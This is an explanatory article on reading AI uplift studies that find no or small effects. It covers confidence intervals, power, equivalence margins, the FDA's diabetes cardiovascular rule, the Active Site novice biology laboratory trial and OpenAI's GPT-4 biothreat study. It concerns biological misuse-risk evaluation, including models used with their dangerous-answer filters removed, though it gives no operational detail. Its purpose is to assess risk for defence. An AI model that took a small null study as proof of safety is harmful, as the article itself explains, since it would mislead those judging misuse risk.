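# Interpreting AI uplift studies that find no effect or a small one

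## What an uplift study measures and how its result is stated

An uplift study is an experiment in which one group of people attempts a task with an AI system and another group attempts the same task without it. The uplift is how much better the group with the AI does. Researchers have run such studies on software development, legal work, teaching and medicine, often to learn whether AI makes people more productive. Other studies are about misuse. AI companies and governments want to know, for example, whether a chatbot could help a person with no scientific training make a biological weapon. Nobody can run that experiment directly, so researchers instead ask volunteers to write a plan that experts grade, or to do laboratory work on harmless materials that requires some of the same skills.

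Researchers do not always use "uplift" to mean the same thing. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 recommendations drawn from medicine, economics, psychology and software engineering, notes that OpenAI has used the word for the gain of one model version over another, with no human participants. The word also presupposes an improvement, which some studies do not find. For that reason, *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), based on interviews with 16 people experienced in running these experiments, calls the term a misnomer, though it is still in use.

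### Why test scores do not settle the question

The easiest way to judge what an AI model could contribute to an attack is to test it on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions that a computer can mark. The questions might cover virology, for instance, or ask the model to find the mistake in a laboratory protocol. While models scored below experts, benchmarks were useful because a model that fails one is unlikely to be much help to anyone. That changed in early 2025. According to a post on the website of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions from the experts' own specialties.

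Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the Biorisk Evaluations of AI Labs Actually Measure the Risk of Developing Bioweapons?*, argue that a low score on an exam-style evaluation is a good sign that a model adds little risk, while a high score is ambiguous because exam questions almost always leave out the complications of real work. Some of those complications are physical. Growing cells without contaminating them, for example, takes practised hands and eyes, a skill biologists call tacit knowledge because it is hard to put into words. Others arise when a person uses the model. Experts write the exam questions in expert terms, but a novice may not know what to ask or may not notice when the answer is wrong.

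Harder benchmarks close part of this gap. *ABC-Bench* (2026) has AI models carry out multi-step biology tasks with software tools, and the leading models match or exceed human experts on it. But no novices take part, so it cannot show what a novice would achieve with the same model. An uplift study measures the model and its user together, as the METR post puts it when describing a trial its author helped run. That is the reason to do one, but it also means the result depends on who the users were and how well they used the model.

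### How researchers build a study

The researchers recruit volunteers and randomly assign each one to either the AI group, which can use AI models and the internet, or the internet-only group. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI differ from people who do not, perhaps in skill or motivation, and comparing them would mix those differences with the effect of the AI. If the groups are randomly assigned and otherwise treated the same, a gap between them can come only from the AI or from chance. Most of the statistics in this field are used to separate these two sources.

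The comparison group keeps the internet because an attacker would have it too, and the question is what the AI adds. Researchers can choose other baselines. Paskov and colleagues heard of studies that gave the comparison group access to human experts. The AI company Reflection compared novices who used its own model with novices who used Kimi K3, another company's model (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). That design measures how much more one model helps than another, not uplift over the internet, and readers who see only the word "uplift" in a headline can easily confuse the two.

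Keeping AI away from the internet-only group is difficult. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting safety tests of AI models, McCaslin and colleagues (2025) warn that participants can go home and use a commercial chatbot after hours, and that a cash bonus for good performance gives them a motive to do so. One of the experts whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed contrasted this with a drug trial, where patients in the comparison group usually have no way of getting the drug. Using AI in this way helps the internet-only group and shrinks the gap between the groups. Some members of the AI group, meanwhile, hardly use the chatbot. Researchers normally count all participants in the group to which they were randomly assigned, whatever they did afterwards, because dropping those who hardly used the AI would undo the randomisation. The main result is therefore the effect of having access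 to the AI, which can be smaller than the effect of using it.

Participants know whether they have a chatbot, but in a careful study the people who mark their work don't know which participants had one.

Before the study starts, researchers choose one outcome to judge it by, the primary endpoint, such as "completes the whole procedure within eight weeks". Ideally, they also register it publicly with a date. Everything else they measure, such as success at single steps, time taken or partial progress, is a secondary outcome. Choosing the primary endpoint in advance makes it harder for researchers to present whichever outcome happened to show an effect as their main result. If the AI made no difference and researchers tested ten unrelated outcomes, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A secondary outcome is still evidence,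 but readers need to know how many others the researchers measured.

Most published studies of biological misuse have used written tasks. OpenAI's 2024 study with GPT-4, by Tejal Patwardhan and colleagues, had participants look up information and write it out. Christopher Mouton, Caleb Lucas and Ella Guest of RAND studied the planning of a biological attack, also in 2024. Ho and Berg note that Meta's trial for Llama 3 and Anthropic's for Claude Opus 4 were text-based too. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, had novices solve biology problems on a computer, with up to 13 hours for some of them. Studies in a physical laboratory are rarer. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, by Romero-Severson and colleagues (2025), describes a small one that was not designed to test a hypothesis. The largest is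 the Active Site trial, which Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

### One invented study, worked through

In a hypothetical study, 200 novices attempt a laboratory procedure. Ten of the 100 in the internet-only group succeed, compared with 15 of the 100 in the AI group.

Two common ways to state the effect are the risk ratio and the risk difference. ("Risk" comes from medicine, where the outcome is usually an illness.) The risk ratio is the success rate with AI divided by the success rate without it, and the risk difference is the first rate minus the second. If 15% of participants succeed with AI and 10% succeed without it, the risk ratio is 1.5 and the risk difference is 5 percentage points. This result could be accurately reported as either "AI raises the success rate by half" or "with AI, five more people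 in a hundred succeed".

The ratio alone doesn't show the starting point. A rise from 2 successes in 100 to 3 gives a ratio of 1.5, and so does a rise from 40 to 60. The ratio also has a ceiling, because no group can do better than 100%. From a starting point of 25%, the highest possible ratio is 4. Ho and Berg found this problem in Anthropic's published account of its Claude Opus 4 trial, where the internet-only baseline was 25% and the threshold for significant additional risk was five times the baseline. That makes 125%, which is possible only if the scale ran past 100%, and Anthropic did not specify the scale. When a study marks work on a scale in this way, its effect is the difference between average marks, and the reasoning below still applies.

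Could the extra five successes be luck? Suppose that the AI made no difference. Then both groups have the same underlying success rate, and the best guess at it is the overall one, 25 out of 200, or 12.5%. Two groups of 100 with the same underlying rate will seldom produce exactly the same number of successes. The typical size of the gap that luck alone opens between them (its standard deviation) is

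√(0.125 × 0.875 × (1/100 + 1/100)) = 0.047, or 4.7 percentage points.

The observed gap of 5 points is 1.07 times its standard error. On the usual bell-curve approximation, if the AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about 29% of the time. This probability is the p-value, which here is 0.29. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05, so this one is not.

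The p-value depends on details of the calculation that vary between studies, though in this example each version is well above 0.05. Researchers who ask only whether the AI *helps* count gaps in that direction alone (a one-sided test), which halves the p-value to 0.14. When few people succeed, the approximation becomes unreliable, and many researchers prefer Fisher's exact test, which counts the possible ways to divide 25 successes between two groups of 100. It gives a two-sided p-value of 0.39 and a one-sided p-value of 0.20.

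The calculation behind p = 0.29 assumes that the AI has no effect, so the result does not mean there is a 29% chance that this assumption is true.

The p-value also leaves out how large the effect might be, and for that there is the confidence interval, the range of effect sizes that the data do not contradict at a stated level, usually 95%. The calculation no longer assumes equal rates, so the uncertainty comes from each group's own result:

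√(0.15 × 0.85/100 + 0.10 × 0.90/100) = 0.047.

The 95% interval extends 1.96 times this amount to either side of the observed difference. That gives 5 ± 9.1, or −4.1 to +14.1 percentage points, and the interval for the risk ratio is 0.71 to 3.2. So the data are compatible with an AI that hinders people and with one that triples their success rate. The interval for the difference includes zero, which means the result is not statistically significant. But the data fit a difference of 10 points about as well as they fit zero, because both are 5 points from the observed difference. The study is therefore no better evidence for "no effect" than for a doubling of the success rate.

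### Power

Suppose the invented study's estimate is exactly right, and the AI raises the success rate from 10% to 15%. A study's power is the probability that it gives a significant result when there is a true effect of a certain size. With 100 people in each group and 10 successes in the internet-only group, the AI group needs 20 successes for p to fall below 0.05 (19 successes give 0.07). The observed effect must therefore be about twice the true one. The study's power is about 19%, so about four in five studies like it would miss the real increase.

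The table gives the power of studies of different sizes when 10% of the internet-only group truly succeed.

| True success rate with AI | 50 people a group | 100 a group | 200 a group | 700 a group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | about 11% | 19% | 33% | 81% |
| 20% | 29% | 51% | 80% | over 99% |
| 25% | 51% | 80% | 98% | over 99% |

Researchers usually aim for a power of 80% or 90%. To reach 80% for a rise from 10% to 15%, they would need nearly 700 people in each group. With 100 in each group, they reach it only if the AI raises success from 10% to 25%. Most real studies are smaller than the invented one. The 16 studies from several fields that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had a median of 110 participants in total. The table is a fair guide for studies that record only success or failure, but it does not apply directly to those that score on a fine scale, which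 can provide more information per participant.

Low power also distorts the results of studies that do find an effect. If the true effect is a 5-point rise but a result must show a gap of 9 or 10 points to be significant, the few significant results will overstate the effect, often by a factor of two. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns about both missed and exaggerated effects.

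The same guidelines recommend a stricter threshold for new claims about AI, p below 0.005, because false positives in a young field set bad precedents. This seems reasonable for a study of whether AI speeds up programmers. In a study of misuse, however, missing a real effect may be the more dangerous mistake, and the stricter threshold makes that mistake more likely. It lowers the power of the invented study from 19% to about 4%.

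A larger sample alone can make the same effect statistically significant. If the invented study had 1,000 people in each group, and 100 succeeded without the AI and 150 with it, the risk ratio would still be 1.5 and the risk difference would still be 5 points. But p would be below 0.001, and the interval for the difference would run from 2.1 to 7.9 points.

### What "not significant" means

A null result is one that is not statistically significant, which means that if the AI had no effect, a difference at least as large as the observed one would occur at least 5% of the time. Statistical significance depends on the data and the size of the study, and it does not measure how large the true effect is or how much harm it could do.

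In summaries and conversation, people tend to restate a non-significant result as one of three simpler claims, none of which follows from it. The first is that there is no effect, but a study as small as the invented one will usually give a non-significant result even when the AI raises success by half. The second is that the effect is small, but the confidence interval may still contain large effects, such as the rise of 14 points in the invented study's interval. The third is that the AI is safe, but a study tests particular models with particular people on one route to harm. As one of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees remarked, finding no uplift on that route does not rule out the routes that nobody studied.

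## Absence of evidence and evidence of absence

A study that finds no significant uplift may provide good evidence that the AI makes little difference, or hardly any evidence at all. Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, drew this distinction for medicine. They objected to doctors calling a trial "negative" when its result is not significant, because the word implies that the trial showed the treatments do not differ, when usually it has only failed to show that they do.

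Altman and Bland give the example of a trial that compared a drug with an injection procedure for internal bleeding. The researchers reported a calculation that called for 1,800 patients but enrolled 100, which gave them a 5% chance of getting a significant result if the difference they considered worthwhile existed. Their 95% confidence interval included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points, but they still concluded that the two treatments were equally effective. The same note describes 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after a heart attack. Only five were significant on their own, but together the trials showed that the drugs cut deaths by 22%. Doctors were slow to appreciate the drugs' value because most of the individual trials had "failed".

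Altman and Bland (2004) were still correcting this mistake nine years later in *Confidence intervals illuminate absence of evidence*. Researchers had tested adenoid removal for children's ear infections and declared the operation ineffective, though their confidence interval included an 18% absolute reduction in risk.

When the question is whether to adopt a new treatment, mistaking absence of evidence for evidence of absence usually leads to caution, since doctors keep the treatment they have. When the question is whether something is hazardous, the same mistake leads to less caution. Altman and Bland gave pesticide residues in drinking water and the possible spread of BSE from cattle as examples, and doubted that a lack of clear evidence justified doing nothing. Misuse of AI is also a possible hazard, so a reader who takes a small null study as proof of safety may fail to guard against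 a real risk.

### Margins and equivalence tests

An ordinary significance test cannot show that an effect is absent. As Halsey (2025), in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, a guide for biologists, puts it, the p-value can argue against the hypothesis of no effect but never for it. To argue for it, or for something close to it, researchers need a margin, which is the smallest effect that would matter, and they need a confidence interval that lies wholly below that margin. An equivalence test combines the two. Hoenig and Heisey (2001), in *The Abuse of Power*, set out a simple version that the statistician Donald Schuirmann published in 1987:

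1. Before collecting data, the researchers fix the margin. In a study of uplift it might be 10 percentage points, if they judge that a smaller increase in success would not change anyone's decision.
2. They reverse the usual starting assumption. Instead of assuming that the AI makes no difference, they assume that it makes a difference at least as large as the margin, and ask whether the data contradict this.
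3. They run the study and calculate a 90% confidence interval. The 90% goes with a 5% error rate because the procedure consists of two one-sided tests, one for each direction, and each leaves 5% outside the interval.
4. If the whole interval lies between minus 10 and plus 10 points, they reject the large effect and conclude that any difference is negligible. If part of the interval lies outside, they can conclude nothing. They have not shown that the effect is large.

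Misuse risk depends on whether a chatbot makes novices better at laboratory work, so researchers can ignore the lower limit of the interval and check only whether the upper limit is below the margin. Medical statisticians use the same one-sided comparison in non-inferiority trials to show that a new drug is not much worse than an old one.

The invented study in the previous section, with 10 successes in 100 without the AI and 15 in 100 with it, fails this test because its 90% interval runs from −2.7 to +12.7 points, past a margin of 10. With 1,000 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval is 2.6 to 7.4 points and the study passes. Its uplift is also statistically significant, which is consistent with passing because the AI helps, but by less than the researchers decided would matter. A significance test alone would have produced the headline "no significant uplift" for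 the small study and "significant uplift" for the large one, although the large one gives far better grounds for reassurance.

The margin has to be set before the results are known, because otherwise any study could pass. The researchers who ran the small study could look at their upper limit of 12.7 and say they only cared about effects above 13. A later reader can still compare a published interval with a threshold set elsewhere for independent reasons, as much of the rest of this section does. Statistics cannot determine the margin, so somebody has to decide how much extra success at a task would be dangerous.

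Reversing the assumption also shifts the burden of proof. Under an ordinary test, a company that wanted to report no significant uplift would do best to run a small, noisy study, but the same study would give it nothing to report under an equivalence test. Hoenig and Heisey argue that in public health and regulation, overlooking a real difference is often a worse mistake than announcing a false one, and that researchers rarely notice they can choose which assumption to test.

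### The diabetes-drug rule

American drug regulators have applied this reasoning to a possible hazard on a large scale. A drug for type 2 diabetes may control blood sugar well and still damage the heart, and heart disease is the main cause of death among people with the condition. In its guidance *Diabetes Mellitus* (December 2008), the US Food and Drug Administration therefore asked companies to show that a new drug did not raise the risk of heart disease unacceptably. Reporting that they had seen no significant increase was not enough.

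The procedure had two stages. According to a later review, *Saxagliptin for the treatment of type 2 diabetes mellitus*, a company pooled its mid-stage and late-stage trials and had reviewers who did not know which patients took the drug confirm each heart attack, stroke and cardiovascular death. The company then calculated the risk ratio and its 95% confidence interval. Before approval, the upper limit of the interval had to be below 1.8. If it was between 1.3 and 1.8, the company could still sell the drug, provided the rest of the evidence was favourable, but had to run another trial after approval. In questions to its advisers in 2018, the FDA restated the final requirement that a company exclude a ratio of 1.3 to conclude that there was no unacceptable increase in risk.

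A drug would still fail with an estimate of 1.0 or lower if the interval was too wide. *Current perspectives on cardiovascular outcome trials in diabetes*, another review, sketches possible outcomes, including an "underpowered" trial, which it counts as a bar to approval. The FDA also told companies to enrol patients at higher risk of heart disease, so that there would be enough heart attacks and strokes for a meaningful comparison.

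When an outcome is rare, the width of the interval for a risk ratio depends almost entirely on how many times the outcome occurs, and hardly at all on how many people take part. If a drug truly makes no difference, a trial needs about 90 heart attacks, strokes and deaths across both groups for an 80% chance of excluding a ratio of 1.8, and about 460 for the same chance of excluding 1.3.

Companies ran the trials. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reported that none of them found a higher risk of heart attacks and strokes caused by blocked arteries, and that some found a lower risk, which led the FDA to approve two of the drugs for preventing cardiovascular deaths. The agency now had evidence of absence, which it could not have had in 2008, and after its advisers reviewed the results, it proposed new draft guidance to replace the 2008 document (FDA, 2020).

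The FDA's rule is hard to copy in an uplift study. A drug company can follow thousands of patients for years while the drug stays the same, but AI companies replace their models within months. There is also no reason to borrow the numbers 1.8 and 1.3, which the FDA chose for an outcome that is already common among diabetics. An uplift study can still use the rule's structure by stating a limit in advance and requiring the top of the interval to stay below it.

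### The Active Site trial

Hong and colleagues published the Active Site trial in February 2026. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant laboratory techniques. Half studied biology or a related subject. After giving everyone four hours of training in using AI models, the researchers randomly assigned 77 people to the AI group and 76 to the internet-only group. The AI group could use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the filters that normally block dangerous answers. Firewalls blocked the internet-only group's access to AI tools. Both groups used their assigned resources only during sessions, on the study's devices.

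For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone in an equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They received safety training but no protocols and no guidance on which equipment or materials to use. The five tasks used harmless materials and together resembled the stages of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The primary endpoint was success at all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group each came from. The researchers counted the 25 people who left or missed too many sessions as failures.

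Four of the 77 people in the AI group met the primary endpoint (5.2%), against five of the 76 in the internet-only group (6.6%). The risk ratio is 0.79, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62. A one-sided Fisher's exact test gave a p-value of 0.76, meaning that if AI access had no effect, the AI group would still get at least four of the nine successes about three-quarters of the time.

Based on pilot simulations, the researchers had expected 18.8% of the internet-only group and 40.4% of the AI group to succeed. About 75 people in each group would have given them 90% power to detect that gap. But the tasks were much harder for novices than expected. With five successes in the internet-only group, the AI group would have needed 13 for a significant result, more than three times as many as it had.

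Hong and colleagues describe their study as a superiority trial, one designed to show that one treatment is better than another, and they report no equivalence margin. They did not set out to show that uplift was small, but a reader can compare their intervals with margins from other sources, as in this table.

| Size of uplift to exclude | Top of the trial's 95% interval | Excluded? |
|---|---|---|
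| Risk ratio of 1.3 (FDA's final limit) | 2.62 | No |
| Risk ratio of 1.8 (FDA's limit before approval) | 2.62 | No |
| Risk ratio of 2.15 (the trial's planned effect) | 2.62 | No |
| Risk ratio of 5 (Anthropic's threshold in its Claude Opus 4 trial) | 2.62 | Yes |
| 5 percentage points | 6.9 | No |
| 10 percentage points | 6.9 | Yes |
| 21.6 percentage points (the trial's planned effect) | 6.9 | Yes |

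Anthropic's threshold applied to a written task, so it is in the table only to show what a loose margin looks like.

If the true success rate is about 6.6% in both groups, a study needs roughly 460 people in each group to have an 80% chance of ruling out a doubling with 95% confidence. That is six times the size of this trial.

### Ratio or percentage points

The table gives opposite results for the planned effect when it is expressed as a ratio and as a difference. The expected rise from 18.8% to 40.4% is a 2.15-fold increase, which the data do not exclude, and also an increase of 21.6 percentage points, which they exclude easily. A writer could therefore cite an interval to claim either that the trial ruled out the planned effect or that it could not rule it out.

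The method used to calculate the intervals does not explain the discrepancy between the risk difference and the risk ratio. For the risk difference, the usual bell-curve approximation gives an interval of −8.8 to +6.1 points, but it is unreliable when only nine people succeed. Hong and colleagues used Newcombe's method, which suits small counts and gives −9.9 to +6.9. Both intervals fall far short of 21.6. For the risk ratio, a common approximation puts the upper limit at 2.8 instead of 2.62, and 2.15 is inside both intervals.

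The verdicts differ because so few people in the internet-only group succeeded. The researchers expected nearly one in five to succeed, and about one in fifteen did. From that baseline, even tripling the success rate would add only 13 percentage points. So the study could rule out a gain of 21.6 points largely because the tasks were hard, and it could have done so almost as easily if the AI had doubled the success rate.

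Trials of heart treatments have the same weakness. *Assessment of Noninferiority Margins in Cardiovascular Medicine Trials* warns that a margin set in absolute terms becomes too lenient when fewer patients than expected suffer the outcome. When the paper recalculated the margins from the rates that actually occurred, the conclusion changed in one trial out of four. It suggests setting margins in both absolute and relative terms. *Through the looking glass*, an explainer on non-inferiority trials, raises a more basic worry. When researchers compare two drugs without a placebo group and find no difference, it may be that neither drug works. Similarly, a laboratory task that almost nobody can finish produces a small difference between the groups.

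The two intervals also don't convert directly into each other. A 2.15-fold increase on the observed 6.6% would be a gain of 7.6 points, slightly above the limit of 6.9. But the baseline rests on only five successes in 76, so the true rate without AI could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 14%. If it is 4%, a 2.15-fold increase adds less than 5 points, which is within the limits of both intervals.

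Percentage points suit questions about people like the participants, and here they give a fairly precise finding. If a hundred more such novices spent eight weeks in this laboratory, having AI would probably enable at most seven more of them to finish all three core tasks.

Estimates of misuse risk usually concern people and settings outside the trial, where the chance of success without AI is unknown and may be tiny. An analyst who believes that one in ten thousand would succeed unaided cannot add 7 percentage points to that. The analyst needs to know how much the AI multiplies the chance, and the trial's results are consistent with anything from a quarter to about two and a half times, so they do not rule out a doubling. The ratio may not carry over either, since help that doubles a 6% chance need not double a 0.01% one, but it is less misleading to apply elsewhere than the percentage-point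 difference.

Halsey recommends using likelihood ratios to measure how strongly the data favour one effect size over another. A likelihood ratio compares how probable the observed result is under two hypotheses. If each hypothesis is given the baseline that fits it best, four successes against five are 1.5 times as probable if the AI makes no difference as they are if it raises the success rate by half. The ratio is 3 when no difference is compared with a 2.15-fold increase, and nearly 40 when it is compared with a five-fold increase. So the trial is decent evidence against a very large uplift, weak evidence against the 2.15-fold uplift it was designed to detect, and close to no evidence against a moderate one. Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, wrote in its summary that the data suggest "with some confidence" that the AI did not have a large effect. That is fair if "large" means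 a five-fold increase, but too strong if it means a two-fold one.

### Calculating power after the result

After a null result, researchers often calculate their study's power. They may want to explain why they found nothing, or to claim that they would have found an effect if there were one. Whether this helps depends on the effect size they use in the calculation.

The most common way to calculate a study's power after the fact uses the effect that the study observed. Hoenig and Heisey show that this adds nothing, because such "observed power" is just the p-value in another form. In a simple one-sided test at the 5% level, a p-value of exactly 0.05 always gives an observed power of 50%, and a higher p-value gives a lower power. So a researcher who reports both a non-significant result and low observed power has reported the same fact twice. For the Active Site trial, a p-value of 0.76 gives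 an observed power of about 1%. That is the chance of detecting a benefit if the AI's true effect is the slight harm that the trial observed, so it doesn't mean that the trial had a 1% chance of success.

Observed power can also lead to a backwards conclusion. If two studies both have null results, the one with higher observed power has the lower p-value, and so the stronger evidence against "no effect". People who rely on observed power would take that study as the better evidence for no effect, reasoning that it had more chance of finding one.

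Hong and colleagues instead took the internet-only group's success rate of 6.6% as given and calculated the trial's power to detect effects of two chosen sizes. The power was about 36% for an odds ratio of 2 and 73% for an odds ratio of 3. (The odds are the number of successes divided by the number of failures.) With an odds ratio of 2, about 12% would succeed with AI, and with an odds ratio of 3, about 17%. The researchers had planned for an odds ratio of 2.9, so on this scale their power to detect the planned effect had dropped from 90% to a little over 70%. For the primary endpoint they used Fisher's exact test, which is stricter than the usual approximations. Recalculating with that test gives lower power, about 24% for an odds ratio of 2 and 59% for an odds ratio of 3.

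The objection that observed power only repeats the p-value does not apply to these figures, because the chosen odds ratios do not come from the observed effect. The Replication Index's *The Use of "Post-Hoc Power" Calculations* (2026) cites earlier methodologists who make the same distinction and warn against extending the criticism of observed power to every calculation researchers do after collecting data. The figures do depend on the data for their baseline of five successes in 76, and a different baseline would give different power.

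Hoenig and Heisey's second objection is to using power to judge which effects a non-significant result makes unlikely. A reader might conclude that a tripling of the odds is unlikely because the trial had a 73% chance of detecting one and did not. That reasoning uses only the fact that the result was not significant, so it would give the same answer whether the AI group had 4 successes or 12. The confidence interval uses the actual counts. Hoenig and Heisey give an example in which an effect lies inside the 95% interval, so the data do not contradict it, although the power to detect that effect was about 97%.

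They also show what goes wrong when researchers treat "not significant, with high power" as a test of equivalence. As a study gets larger, smaller differences become significant, so the observed difference must be closer to zero before researchers may declare equivalence. More data therefore make equivalence harder to establish, which is absurd. In the invented study with 1,000 people in each group, researchers using this method could not conclude that the uplift was small, because the 5-point gap was significant, whereas the equivalence test let them conclude it.

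The Active Site trial uses its power figures to explain why it was uninformative about completing the whole sequence, and they are sound for that purpose. Readers who want to know which effects remain possible can ignore them and look at the interval.

### The 2.6-fold upper bound

The number 2.62 appears in the paper for two different quantities, which match by coincidence. One is the upper limit of the confidence interval for the primary endpoint, calculated from the nine successes. The other comes from a statistical model that Hong and colleagues fitted after seeing the results, and they cite this second figure when they write that the trial excludes "effects over 2.6X".

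The researchers built the model because so few people finished the whole sequence that the primary endpoint gave little information. Many more succeeded at individual tasks, with well over half succeeding at growing cells, for example. The model therefore pools the results of all five tasks. It gives each participant one skill level that applies to every task, and it treats the tasks as related, which pulls the estimate for each task towards the average of the others. The researchers then used the model to predict how new participants would do on a new task of the same kind. The predicted risk ratio is 1.42 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), with a probability of about 85% that it is above 1.

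So the bound applies to success at one "typical" laboratory task of this sort, not to completing the workflow. For the workflow, the same model gives a ratio of 1.32 and an interval of 0.69 to 2.35. Active Site's summary rounds this interval to 0.69 to 2.4 and calls it uplift for the average novice. One commentary on the trial, *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), describes the 1.4-fold estimate as an improvement in "step-by-step advancement". But step-by-step advancement is a third quantity, progress through the steps within a task, which the researchers analysed with a separate model and expressed as odds ratios.

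The difference between a task and a workflow matters because gains multiply across steps. If AI raised the success rate 1.42-fold at each of three independent steps, it would raise the rate for all three together 2.9-fold. A limit on the effect at one step therefore does not apply to a longer procedure, and a real attempt at misuse would involve more steps than this trial did. Hong and colleagues note that they left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory, and that participants did the tasks separately instead of joining them into one project.

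The bound may depend on the choice of model. The researchers tried four versions, with and without pooling across tasks and with and without individual skill, and report that the pooled estimates were broadly similar while those for single tasks varied. They chose among the versions by how well each predicted data not used in the fitting. The two that included individual skill scored almost the same (−309.0 and −310.8, where higher is better), so there is little basis for preferring either. The interval for a new task also depends on how much uplift varies from task to task, which is hard to estimate from only five tasks. One of the five, a warm-up exercise in measuring small volumes of liquid, was so easy that 78% of the internet-only group succeeded, so its ratio cannot exceed about 1.3.

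The result of a Bayesian analysis also depends on the prior, an initial assumption about which effects are plausible, and the prior has more influence when data are scarce. The paper describes its priors only as "weakly informative", meaning that they pull the estimates slightly away from extreme values.

The choice of prior can change the result considerably, as a simplified calculation on the primary endpoint shows. The researchers' own model is much more refined and draws on far more successes, so it should be less sensitive to the prior. With no prior assumption, the upper limit for the risk ratio is 2.8. With a prior that puts 95% of its weight on effects between a seven-fold decrease and a seven-fold increase, it falls to 2.5. A more sceptical prior, with 95% of its weight between about a 2.7-fold decrease and a 2.7-fold increase, brings it to just under 2.0. Each of these priors is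 defensible for a study of novices with chatbots, and nine successes are too few to show which is right. If a two-fold margin had been set in advance, the trial would have passed with the sceptical prior and failed in the other two cases.

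## Positive trends that are not significant

In many uplift studies with a null result, the AI group still did somewhat better than the internet-only group. This difference is weak evidence that the AI helps. How weak it is depends on how many comparisons the researchers made and whether the results that point the same way come from different participants.

### OpenAI's GPT-4 study

An early and much-disputed example is OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024). The company recruited 50 biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. It randomly assigned 25 people from each cohort to use GPT-4 plus the internet and the other 25 to use the internet alone. Each participant wrote answers to five research tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat. Specialists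 who did not know which participants had used GPT-4 scored the answers out of ten for accuracy, completeness and innovation. The company also recorded how long each task took and how difficult participants found it.

Experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy and 0.82 points higher for completeness than experts without it. For students, the differences were 0.25 and 0.41 points. GPT-4 did not make participants more innovative or faster, and they did not find the tasks easier. Part of the gain in completeness may come from writing habits, because language models produce long answers while people who search websites do not always write down every detail they find. Experts also used a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while students used the ordinary version, which sometimes refused.

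OpenAI ran a one-sided t-test, which compares the gap between two average scores with the spread of scores inside the groups, for each measure, task and cohort. It then applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. OpenAI does not state that number, but five measures, five tasks and two cohorts make 50, which would put the threshold at 0.001. If GPT-4 made no difference and the 50 tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 92% without the correction and at most 5% with it. None of the differences was significant after the correction.

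The correction makes real effects harder to detect. With 25 people in each group, an uncorrected one-sided test has an 80% chance of detecting a gain of about 0.7 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely individual scores spread). With a threshold of 0.001, that chance falls to about 24%. OpenAI acknowledged that its study could detect only very large effects. It also wrote that many modern statistical methods aim to minimise false positives, while in tests of model risk a false negative may be far worse.

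In a footnote, the company adds that if it had assessed only total accuracy, it would not have adjusted for multiple comparisons and the difference would have been significant. It does not specify the cohort, but it almost certainly means the experts, because the students' gain of 0.25 would be significant only if their total scores had a standard deviation as small as about half a point on a ten-point scale. The footnote also puts a rough upper limit on the effect on experts. A one-sided p-value below 0.05 means that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely above zero. The interval is symmetric around the experts' gain of 0.88, so its upper end must be below 1.8 points.

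### The dispute over the correction

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a frequent critic of AI companies, objected to the Bonferroni correction soon after the study appeared. He argued that statisticians use it to guard against researchers trying many comparisons with no prior hypothesis and reporting the one that happens to work. This study, he said, had an obvious hypothesis from the start, that people with a chatbot would give more accurate answers. He called the correction the opposite of p-hacking because it made a result that he thought should count as significant look insignificant. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, also described this objection as the core of the public criticism.

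The correction is defensible because OpenAI's write-up does not name a primary endpoint, and accuracy was one of five measures in each of two cohorts. A reader who singles out the experts' accuracy afterwards has picked one of ten results, and the largest of the four gains that the company reported. If completeness had risen more, it could have seemed the obvious hypothesis instead. Holm's method, a common alternative with more power overall, would not have helped, because it holds the smallest p-value to the same threshold as Bonferroni and stops if that one fails.

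Which side is right depends on the claim. A claim that GPT-4 helped with one particular task out of five needs a correction, because any of the five could have stood out by chance. To claim that GPT-4 made experts more accurate overall, one test is enough, provided the researchers chose it beforehand. Marcus himself asked for a larger follow-up with experts and a single preregistered test without a correction. That is the right remedy, and by asking for it he acknowledged what the original study lacked. Until then, the 0.88-point gain is moderate evidence that GPT-4 helped experts find information, which is much stronger than "not statistically significant" suggests.

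Some of Marcus's other arguments are weaker. He notes that on each of the five tasks, more experts in the AI group than in the internet-only group scored at least 8 out of 10. He counts this as significant because, if either group were equally likely to lead on each task, the AI group would have only a 1 in 32 chance of leading on all five. But that calculation assumes the tasks are independent, and the same 50 people did all five. If the random assignment happened to put stronger biologists in the AI group, that group would tend to lead on every task.

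As a simple model, suppose that GPT-4 makes no difference and that a person's results on any two tasks have a correlation of 0.5. The AI group's lead on each task then behaves like a random number specific to that task minus a random number shared by all five tasks, with all six drawn independently from the same distribution. The AI group leads on every task only if the shared number is the lowest of the six, which has a 1 in 6 chance, so leading on every task would not be unusual.

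He also points out that on one task four of the 25 experts with GPT-4 reached 8 out of 10, compared with one of the 25 without it, and reads this as a fourfold rise. Fisher's exact test gives a one-sided p-value of 0.17, and the 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 0.5 to more than 30. He also chose this comparison from ten after seeing the table.

### Active Site's results for single tasks

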